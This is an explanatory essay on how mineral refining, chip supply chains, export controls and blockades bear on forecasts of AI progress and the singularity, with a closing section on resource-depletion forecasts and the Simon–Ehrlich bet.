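# How politics, geography and the supply of materials affect forecasts of the singularity

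## How materials reach a technology and how the supply can be cut

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which technology, driven by machines that improve themselves, changes faster than people can predict or control. People who forecast it, or who forecast very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) more generally, mostly extend worldwide trends in total computing power, the price of a calculation or economic output. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045. But the chips come from a handful of factories and the metals from particular mines and refineries, each under a government that can stop the goods at its border. Researchers seldom study AI forecasts and the supply of materials together. Carayannis, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain*, describe a gap between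 scholars who study AI and those who study minerals, and note how little data there is on which minerals AI uses.

Most versions of the singularity rest on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a better one. In 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, said that the singularity had begun, but other technologists doubt that it will ever come. Some of the gains from Good's feedback loop need no new hardware, because better software gets more out of existing chips. The rest depend on manufacturing the better chips that the AI systems design.

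### From the data centre back to the ore

An AI chip in a data centre is made up of several chips. Processor dies, which do the arithmetic, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Joining them is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor dies and does the packaging, while three firms make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

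In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and of HBM in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor capacity. Makers of phones and PCs use the same processor factories, so an AI company short of processors can outbid them. If HBM or packaging runs short, there are hardly any other buyers to outbid, so making more chips requires more factories.

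One step further back, a fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have nearly 90% of the world's wafer capacity, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The supply is more vulnerable than that figure suggests, because a fab set up for power chips cannot switch to advanced processors or memory.

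The fabs in turn depend on toolmakers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* lists less well-known cases, with market data from around 2021. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist, and Japan and the United States together supplied 93% of advanced photomasks, the stencils for the circuit patterns. A high share does not always make a chokepoint. Japan also had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but these are fairly simple and five other countries make them.

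Fabs also consume chemicals, blank wafers and gases such as helium. Taiwanese factories buy their chemicals and wafers from the United States, Europe and Japan, and the think tank interface points out that no region has the whole supply chain on its own territory. Many of the metals in a data centre are used only outside the processor. Bradshaw and Munro (2025), in *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction*, mention germanium for fibre-optic cable and neodymium for the magnets in cooling fans and hard disks. Indium goes into lasers, solder and the coating of data-centre cables. According to the US Geological Survey's yearly data sheet *Indium* (2026), China refined 760 tons of it in 2025 and South Korea, the next largest refiner, 180 tons. The ores come from a wider range of places, and copper is mined on every inhabited continent.

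### Why refining gathers in one place

Ore has to be mined where it is found, but a refinery can be built almost anywhere, so refining ends up where building and running a plant costs least. For most minerals, that has been China. Bradshaw and Munro attribute this to state subsidies and looser environmental and social rules, which let Chinese refiners undercut foreign ones. Countries that mine their own ore now send it to China for processing. For rare earths, a group of 17 metals used mainly in strong magnets, Bradshaw and Munro put China's share at 60–70% of mining but as much as 90% of processing.

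A country's lead in refining is self-reinforcing. The International Energy Agency reported in July 2026 that a refining project outside the dominant country costs from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Few firms elsewhere still make the equipment, and the skilled workers are where the plants are. Excluding rare earths, the top refining country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Rare earth refining became modestly less concentrated because of new plants in the United States and growth in Malaysia.

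Copper smelters, for example, charge a fee for turning a mine's concentrate into metal. China built so many smelters that its share of world capacity rose from about 15% in 2005 to half in 2025. As a result, smelters now compete for too little concentrate, and the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero. Smelters outside China run at less than 70% of capacity, compared with about 85% in China. If some of those outside China close, the world will have fewer places to process copper ore, though no less ore.

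A cut in the supply of copper or zinc may also reduce the supply of other metals, because smelters often recover small quantities of them along with the copper or zinc. A by-product material is one that producers recover only while making another, called the host. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) gives the average gallium content of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, as 50 parts per million, or 50 grams per tonne, which is too little to justify opening a bauxite mine. In 2015 Nassar and colleagues examined 62 metals and metalloids and found that 38 of them are produced mostly as by-products. Production of 18 of those 38 is also concentrated in a few countries, and almost none of the supply is recycled from worn-out goods.

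The supply of such a material barely responds to its own price. If a metal brings in 5% of a mine's revenue and its price doubles, the mine's revenue rises by only 5%, about the same as if the price of the main metal had risen by 5%. That is too little for a mine manager to dig a new pit. A high price can persuade refineries to recover metal they used to throw away, which can add a good deal to supply at first, but once every refinery does so, output can grow only as fast as that of the main metal.

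The statistics partly support the claim that the supply of by-product metals barely responds to demand for them. *The impact of by-product production on the availability of critical metals* found correlations of 0.79 to 0.96 between the output of base metals and of their by-products, and weaker ones, from 0.09 to 0.75, between their prices. Correlations like these would also appear if both outputs simply grew with the world economy. In *Modeling interconnected minerals markets with multicommodity supply curves*, Ryter, Bhuwalka and colleagues (2025) instead modelled copper, nickel and cobalt together at the level of single mines. They tuned the model on 2001–2021 and ran 125 combinations of future demand. About 99% of cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, yet in the model stronger demand for cobalt changed copper and nickel output, because cobalt revenue helps to decide whether some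 mines open or close. By-product supply can therefore respond to demand, even if for most by-products it barely does.

### Measuring the risk

Researchers call a material critical when it is important to an economy and its supply is at high risk of interruption. *YSTAFDB, a unified database of material stocks and flows for sustainability science* describes the three dimensions on which the industrial ecologist Thomas Graedel and colleagues at Yale score criticality. Supply risk is the chance that mines and scrap together will not meet demand, over five to ten years for a company or country and over decades for the world. Vulnerability to supply restriction is the damage a shortage would do, which depends on how much people use the material and how easily they can replace it. Environmental implications are the harm done by producing the material, which also affects supply because it provokes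 opposition and regulation.

The overall score can mislead because it is a weighted sum, so a material that hardly anybody needs can still get a fairly high score from the other two criteria. The label "critical" is also partly political. Some participants in Carayannis and colleagues' workshop questioned whether scholars should rely on official lists of critical minerals at all.

Supply concentration, one ingredient of supply risk, is easier to pin down. The usual measure, which economists know as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the producers' percentage shares:

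H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market supplied by one country scores 100² = 10,000, while one split equally among ten countries scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight. This is appropriate because losing a supplier with 60% of the market is far more disruptive than losing one with 1%.

The index for gallium is close to the maximum. By Schnebele's estimates, China made about 900,000 kg of primary gallium in 2025, Russia 6,000 and Japan 3,000, so the index is 99.0² + 0.7² + 0.3², or about 9,800. By the figures in *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), Chile mined 23.0% of the world's copper, Congo (Kinshasa) 13.9%, Peru 11.7% and China 7.8%. The index for mined copper is therefore about 1,050, of which these four countries contribute about 920 and all the smaller producers roughly 130. The index for refined copper is between those for mined copper and gallium.

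| 2025 | Gallium, primary production | Copper, mining | Copper, refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest producer | China, 99% | Chile, 23% | China, 48% |
| Second largest | Russia, 0.7% | Congo (Kinshasa), 14% | Congo (Kinshasa), 10% |
| Concentration index | about 9,800 | about 1,050 | about 2,540 |
| Number of equal producers with the same index | 1 | 9 or 10 | 4 |

The last row shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is perhaps the easiest way to read it. Copper mining is as concentrated as if nine or ten countries had equal shares, and copper refining as if four did. Refining is far more concentrated for the average mineral in the IEA's survey, where the top country's 72% share alone adds about 5,200 points to the index.

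The index doesn't account for who owns a mine or how badly the world needs the material. It counts a mine in Congo as Congolese even if a Chinese company owns it, and Chinese firms have often bought established mines there. Copper has a moderate index, but the United States still added it to its list of critical minerals in November 2025.

### Depletion, delay and denial

A shortage can have three causes. The ore can run out (depletion). Demand can grow faster than anyone can build mines and factories, even when there is plenty of ore (delay). Or somebody can stop existing goods from reaching the buyer (denial).

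People worry most about materials running out, but depletion explains supply shortages least. Flanagan puts copper reserves at 980 million tons and mine output at 23 million tons a year, so reserves equal about 43 years of output. This doesn't predict when copper will run out, because reserves include only the deposits that companies have surveyed and could mine at a profit. The latest US assessment of the world's copper put identified resources at 1.5 billion tons and undiscovered resources at 3.5 billion. The world's bauxite contains over a million tons of gallium, more than a thousand times a year's production, but producers can extract it only as fast as the aluminium industry processes the ore.

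A shortage of packaging capacity held back the output of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded through 2025 and the pressure eased, but then memory ran short. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the industry expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Copper may also run short, though later. The IEA compares planned mines with expected demand and projects a shortfall of 25% in 2035, down from the 30% it projected a year earlier. Because the projection changes as companies announce new projects, it is better read as a warning to investors than as a prediction of an actual shortage.

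Denial takes several forms, and the first three need only a government's signature:

- **Licence.** Exporters must ask permission, and officials can refuse or simply take their time. China's licences for heavy rare earths in April 2025 led some carmakers to halt production.
- **Ban.** The state forbids the sale, to everyone or to one country, as China did with gallium for the United States in December 2024.
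- **Quota.** The state caps the amount. Cobalt prices rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports.
- **Blockade.** Somebody closes the route. Half of the world's seaborne sulphur normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which closed in 2026 during the conflict in the Middle East.
- **Attack.** Somebody damages the mine, plant or ship, or its computers. A criminal group hacked an Australian rare-earth miner that had divested from China, as Bradshaw and Munro recount, and Ukraine most likely stopped making primary gallium in 2022, the year Russia invaded.

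Prices help to show why a material is scarce. When ore runs out or factories can't keep up with demand, the price rises everywhere. When a state restricts exports, buyers abroad pay more than buyers at home. In mid-2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and Chinese plants had run at little more than half their capacity the year before. The shortage in Europe came from export restrictions rather than a lack of ore.

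One cause of a supply cut can also trigger another. Refineries use sulphuric acid to process copper, cobalt, nickel and rare earths. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off supplies of sulphur, which is used to make the acid, China restricted its acid exports in May 2026. Several of these materials became more expensive to produce, and in some refining the acid became a larger cost than energy.

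Depletion, delay and denial affect forecasts of progress differently. True depletion would slow progress permanently unless a substitute was found. Delay postpones progress by as long as construction takes. Denial can slow one country without slowing its rival, and it can end suddenly, as when China suspended its gallium ban for a year in November 2025.

### What softens a shortage

When supply is cut, stockpiles help immediately but not for long. American users of gallium held 3,400 kg at the end of 2025 and used 19,000 kg that year, so they had about two months' supply. Larger stockpiles would be cheap. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of under $900 million a year.

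Traders can reroute a supply within weeks to months by finding another port or another country to buy through. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kg, although China's ban was in force for most of the year. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kg of primary gallium, so much of the rest was probably Chinese metal shipped through third countries, and some was probably old stock and recycled scrap. Buyers paid about 30% more per kilogram. Rerouting works well against a ban aimed at one buyer but poorly against a blockade or the destruction of a plant, because there may be nothing to reroute.

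Recycling adds to supply slowly because the additional metal has to come from goods that have worn out. Factories can collect their own offcuts within months, but this mostly returns metal they had already bought. The IEA expects average recycling rates for the main energy minerals to rise from around 10% to close to 20% by 2040. AI hardware contributes little so far. Participants in the 2025 workshop said that operators burn old chips because recovering the minerals is unprofitable.

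Substitution can take months where the replacement is already on the market, as with aluminium for copper in power cables. It can take years where engineers have to redesign and requalify a chip, and gallium has no effective substitute in many military uses. Until they can substitute, buyers hardly cut back when prices rise. Ryter and colleagues use a price elasticity of demand of −0.05 for copper, which means that a 10% rise in price reduces demand by about 0.5%. Their demand equation implies that if 1% of the copper supply were lost and nothing else changed, the price would have to rise by about 22% before demand matched supply. For cobalt, with an elasticity of −0.45, the price would have to rise by about 2%.

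New supply is the lasting remedy for a shortage, but usually the slowest. TSMC relieved the packaging shortage in about a year by expanding a process it already ran. A new mine or an independent refining industry takes longer. The IEA estimates that a second supply chain for rare-earth magnets would take roughly a decade and $60 billion. Investors could also lose money if export controls are lifted. A gallium plant in Europe may look profitable while gallium sells there for five times the Chinese price, but if China lifts its controls, the price could collapse before investors recover their money. For small markets like gallium, the IEA therefore suggests that governments help pay for construction and also protect new producers against swings in price and sales, for instance with a guaranteed minimum price.

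## What forecasts of AI and the singularity assume about supply

Forecasts of the singularity rarely mention mines, refineries or export licences, but they all assume something about supply. Kurzweil assumes that engineers will overcome any limit. Researchers who forecast computing power mostly assume that chip factories will keep expanding about as fast as their owners plan. Hardly any forecasters estimate the probability that a war or a government will stop this expansion.

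### Accelerating returns and the S-curve

Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up. Kurzweil accepts that every technology reaches a limit. In his account, a single technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then exponentially, and then levels off. As it nears its limit, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement, which then starts an S-curve of its own. Joined end to end, these S-curves add up to an exponential. For example, manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and then transistors, which work differently, replaced them. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in computing so far, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

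The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the combined curve must level off too. According to Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, every exponential that describes real growth is the early part of some S-curve. The usual S-curve is the logistic, in which growth depends both on the amount already reached, N, and on the room left below a ceiling, M:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M)

While N is tiny compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and N grows exponentially at the rate r. As N approaches M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The equation implies that the S-curve falls below its original exponential by the fraction N/M, so at 13% of the ceiling it is 13% lower. Modis places the "knee", the point where growth begins to look explosive, at no more than about 13% of the ceiling. A knee at 13% would leave room for growth by a factor of about 8. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*,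 Modis rounds this to one order of magnitude, far less than a singularity would need.

At 1% of the ceiling, the logistic and exponential curves differ by only 1%, too little to detect in data as rough as the history of technology. A forecaster who sees exponential growth therefore can't tell whether the ceiling is ten times or ten thousand times higher than the current level. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tests the exponential trend more directly. It predicts three major milestones in the history of complexity, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis finds none of them. The logistic curve puts the next one around 2033. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a milestone. If the AI systems of the 2020s count, one came about a decade earlier than the logistic curve predicts.

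Neither Kurzweil nor Modis treats supply as a matter of place or politics. The limits Kurzweil describes come from design. Vacuum tubes, for example, stopped shrinking because of how they worked, not because anyone had cut off the supply of tungsten. He does point out that computing kept getting cheaper through two world wars and the Great Depression, which is some evidence that political shocks average out over a century. This is weaker evidence about the present, because several countries were building calculating machines in those decades and no single company made a part that all of them needed.

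The ceiling in Modis's equation, M, is a constant that the forecaster fits to past data. It could in principle represent any limit, including a shortage of ore or an export ban. But a blockade that began one year and ended the next would slow growth only temporarily, and the equation can't be used to predict when that might happen.

### Forecasts of computing power

More recent forecasters have asked how much compute, or computing power, a developer could obtain to train a single AI model. They can check this narrower question against the plans of factories and power companies. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, written in 2024, started from the trend at the time, when the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used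 for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The researchers then estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow. Their ranges are 80% confidence intervals, and the last column converts them into multiples of GPT-4's compute.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 500–15,000 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 1,000–100,000 |
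| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 5,000–250,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 3,000–10 million |
| Delays in passing data between chips | – | 150,000–5 million |

Power is the tightest constraint. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would grow to about 90 by 2030 at 15% a year. Uses other than AI would take 60 of those, leaving 30. Epoch AI estimated that one company could devote about 26% of that, or 8 gigawatts, to a single training run. A run that continued the trend in training compute would need about 6. Chip supply is less restrictive. Factories were increasing their output of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by roughly 30–100% a year. At that pace, one developer could have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for training by 2030, while a run on the same trend would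 need fewer than 20 million.

This calculation considers politics almost entirely in relation to electricity supply. Epoch AI mentions the approvals that power plants and transmission lines need, and governments' and cloud companies' promises to cut carbon emissions, but suggests that political resistance may give way if the government wants advanced AI badly enough. In a note on chips, it says that supply is highly concentrated in firms such as TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, and uses this to justify modelling Nvidia alone, since Nvidia's rivals would face the same limits. That is reasonable while the factories are running, but if one of them stopped, Nvidia and its rivals would all lose their supply of chips.

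The wide range for chips reflects uncertainty about how fast factories will expand, and it does not allow for such a loss. The bottom of the range assumes slow growth in packaging and memory, and none of the model's four components represents a war or an export control. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later study, lists tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, but still concludes that growth will probably continue to 2030.

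*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, is more optimistic about chips. It estimates that chip production could support training runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, compared with 10,000 times on the existing trend. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the report appears to use the same Epoch AI study. It repeats Epoch AI's estimate that a single company holds 10–40% of the world's AI chips in data centres. Epoch AI's middle estimate for chips works out at about 45,000 times GPT-4's compute, so 100,000 is in the upper half of its range.

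A tenfold margin would absorb several years of disappointing expansion, but it would do little for a developer who lost the only supplier of an essential part, because most of the spare capacity is in the same factories as the rest. Bengio and colleagues worry more about money, and call continued investment a major reason for uncertainty. They mention export controls on chips in one sentence, in a passage on why businesses are slow to adopt AI. They also present four OECD scenarios. In the one where progress slows, the causes include bottlenecks in hardware, natural resources and energy. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell how much weight to give a shortage of materials.

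AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, requires less compute, but sooner. In it, AI companies train models with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assessed whether the supply chain could deliver this and expected the world's AI compute to grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or by a factor of 2.25 a year. In the forecast, the output of memory and packaging each grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. The output of advanced wafers grows by a factor of only 1.1 a year, but the share used for AI chips grows by a factor of 1.5, so the supply of wafers for AI also grows by a factor of about 1.6. Most of that growth therefore comes from outbidding the makers of phones and PCs.

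This forecast names the suppliers at each step, which makes it more useful for studying supply than a single growth rate. It doesn't cover what would happen if one of them stopped supplying. In the scenario, Chinese leaders consider taking action against Taiwan, but the supply of chips continues.

Dean's forecast of world supply has so far been too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and its *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. But AI progress fell behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. A worldwide chip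 shortage therefore probably doesn't explain the delay.

### Longer lead times and larger shares

Compute may grow more slowly even if nobody cuts off supplies. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compares how long a company waits for compute at different levels of spending. Below $30 million, it can rent chips almost at once, and up to about $1 billion, it can buy them in around six months. For $3 billion of compute, it needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion, it needs a very large data centre and a power plant, which take two to three years. At around $300 billion, it needs new cutting-edge chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait.

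Investors add to the delay because they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion in one go. They fund one stage and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each stage takes longer than the last, and the delays add up. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and on a simple extrapolation a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moves that date to around 2035 to account for the longer lead times.

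The five-year delay is a rough figure. The same article gives the extra wait as eight months, or possibly four, for each tenfold increase. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The slowdown also hasn't shown up in spending yet. The extrapolation used growth of 2.2 times a year, but OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The lead times are harder to dispute, and a forecaster can also use them to estimate how long it would take to replace a destroyed factory. Part of that time is political. Permits can add years to building an American chip factory, and federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018.

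*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, even without a disruption such as a port blockade. At that rate, it would take another 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

For now, leading AI companies can expand faster than chip production by outbidding other users, because they use only part of the available compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' models, the recommendation systems behind social media feeds, and much else. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips.

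The largest AI companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's stock grows for long. If the top two have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year and passes 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling spending on chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

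The unused share would also soften a supply cut, but only briefly. If every chip factory in the world stopped, two companies with 20% of the existing compute between them could still grow their compute fivefold by taking over the rest. At fourfold growth a year, that would last about 14 months. The actual period would be shorter, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and are unlikely to give it up.

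### Multiplying in war and regulation

One forecast does quantify political risk. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They defined this as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks for no more than a human would cost, which is a much higher bar than very capable AI. They divided the path to it into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

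| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Companies massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
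| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |
| All ten steps | 0.4% |

The forecast depends surprisingly little on war and regulation. It puts the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment at 38%. If all five were certain not to happen, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to 1.1%. Ruling out war alone would raise it to less than 0.6%. The forecast is low mostly because of the first five steps, especially the 16% chance it gives to cheap running costs.

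Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct in principle. The probability that A, B and C all happen is the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given both. The later terms are hard to estimate because they describe a world that has already changed a great deal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this. They reasoned that a world well on its way to transformative AGI would face higher risks of disruption from war, regulation and engineered pandemics, but a lower risk from natural pandemics.

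Critics say that the method still pushes the answer down, which some call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability of 97% or 99%, so each extra step lowers the answer further, and a general bias towards caution has a large effect. If the true chance of failure at each of the ten steps were half of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated, the answer would be 12%, thirty times their figure. An error of that size is easy to make, since most people would struggle to say whether the chance of failing to build good robots is 40% or 20%.

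Steps can also overlap or turn out to be unnecessary. One reader, commenting on the online summary, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. A later step covers the chance that those algorithms take too long to run, so the calculation might count the same difficulty twice. It leaves out any path that avoids a step. If AIs that learned slowly could share what they had learned, for instance, the second step would matter much less.

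Another problem with the 70% for war is that it covers the 20 years from 2023. If the 30% risk were spread evenly over those years, it would be about 1.8% a year, and somebody who expected transformative AGI by 2027 would subtract only about 7% for war. The discount for politics should therefore be larger for later dates, which leave more time for something to go wrong.

None of this justifies leaving war out of a compute forecast, because that amounts to assuming a 100% chance of avoiding it, which is harder to defend than 70%. A forecaster who gave transformative AGI a 50% chance by 2043 without considering war would lower that to 35% after accepting Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 70%. That is a sizeable correction, and it doesn't require accepting the other nine steps.

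### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project now expects some of the events in AI 2027 within about a year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

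In the revised forecast, all the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without it. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations of researchers' productivity, the number of tasks Anthropic has automated, and similar trends gave dates for the AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters' full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

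The prediction for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This political condition is important because Lifland and colleagues are urging companies to pause and governments to sign an international agreement. But it covers only a slowdown that somebody chooses in order to slow AI, not a blockade or an earthquake that stops chip production. Read literally, the forecast already includes the chance of such an interruption in supply, yet none of the methods in their summary has a term for it.

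The omission matters less with a date this close than it would in a forecast for 2043, because there is little time for a disruption to occur. It still matters somewhat, because if the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, chips that entered service in 2027 would provide two-thirds of the compute running at the end of that year.

How much the supply of chips matters depends on why AI progress sped up. If AI systems are finding better methods by reasoning alone, a year without new chips might slow progress only a little. The economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts that reasoning alone explains the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that compute for experiments is a likely driver. Researchers need chips to find out whether an idea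 works, so a forecast based on faster research may also be a forecast of more chips. Tadepalli also objects to the step from AI that can do AI research to AI that outdoes experts in every field. That step may require data from outside AI research, and METR's findings about Anthropic don't show how quickly AI could get it.

### Software, chips and mass production

These forecasts depend on supply to very different degrees. Some need mainly better software on chips that already exist. The November 2026 update comes closest to this, since it predicts that automated researchers will find ways to get more capability from a given amount of compute. A cut in chip supply would affect such a forecast only by limiting how many experiments researchers could run, or how many copies of the AI researcher a company could run. Cuts in materials further back in the supply chain would take longer still to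 have an effect, because factories hold stocks and finished chips keep working for years.

Epoch AI's study of 2030, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the compute forecast behind AI 2027 all assume a growing supply of chips. The growth rates they project are possible only if supplies of processors, memory, packaging and electricity all keep expanding, because the slowest to expand limits the total. Kurzweil's forecast also depends on supply, although he would expect something other than today's silicon chips to do the computing by 2045. Whatever replaced them would need its own materials and factories, and extrapolating a trend can't show where those would be.

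A forecast can also move from one group to another partway through. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* predicts that AI will become able to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) just as the industry runs out of ways to expand compute quickly. From then on, limited supplies of chip-printing scanners and skilled workers would hold back the AI, however good its software.

The most demanding forecasts need mass physical production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require large numbers of cheap robots as well as chips. Forecasts of an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more factories and more robots, require the number of robots to double repeatedly. A forecaster concerned only with software can mostly ignore the price of magnets and copper, but anyone who expects billions of robots has to explain where the metal for their motors, wiring and bodies will come from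 and who will refine it.

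## Forecasts of resource depletion and the cobalt shortages

Long before anyone forecast AI progress from the supply of chips, forecasters predicted that a lack of raw materials would end economic growth. The best-known such prediction came from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Like Kurzweil, they worked with totals for the whole world, but they expected decline rather than acceleration. Cobalt, a metal used in batteries, magnets and jet engines, is a useful test of such forecasts because buyers have feared a shortage three times since the book appeared, in 1978, around 2018 and in 2025.

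### How World3 runs out of resources

The book's forecasts came from a computer model called World3. It has a single stock of non-renewable resources, which stands for every metal and fossil fuel on Earth. The stock starts in 1900 at a trillion units, enough for about 250 years at the rate at which people were using resources in 1970. Use rises with population and with industrial output per person. As the stock shrinks, companies have to work poorer deposits, so extraction ties up a growing share, f, of industrial capital. Only the rest of the capital makes goods:

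industrial output = capital × (1 − f) / 3

In the book's standard run, f stays at 5% while at least 60% of the stock remains. It reaches 10% when half is left and 50% when 30% is left. By then the same capital produces only about half as many goods as before, too few to replace machines as they wear out, so the economy shrinks. In this run, the decline begins in the first half of the twenty-first century.

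The size of the stock is a single parameter that anyone running the model can change. OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario 2*, the documentation for a later version, explains how to start with two trillion units and keep f at 5% until only a fifth of the stock is left. With these settings, industry grows for about 20 years longer before pollution brings it down. Even without the pollution, the extra resources would not last very long, because when use grows exponentially, doubling the stock makes it last only roughly one doubling time longer.

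World3 models the world as one region, with no countries, trade or wars, so resources can run out but governments can't withhold them. It also combines all nonrenewable resources into a single stock, so cobalt can't become scarce while copper and oil are plentiful. World3 may therefore underestimate the total supply of materials and overestimate the supply of any particular one.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

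The economist Julian Simon rejected such forecasts. He argued that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by finding more of it, using less or replacing it. As Donella Meadows later recounted, Simon offered to bet on any resource and any date, and to pay if the price had risen by then. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford ecologist who had written *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues.

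Ehrlich's side chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 noted how much of each metal $200 would buy. Ten years later, the same quantities would be priced again, adjusted for inflation. Simon would pay any increase over the original $1,000, and Ehrlich's side would pay any decrease. By 1990 the world had about 800 million more people, but all five metals had become cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

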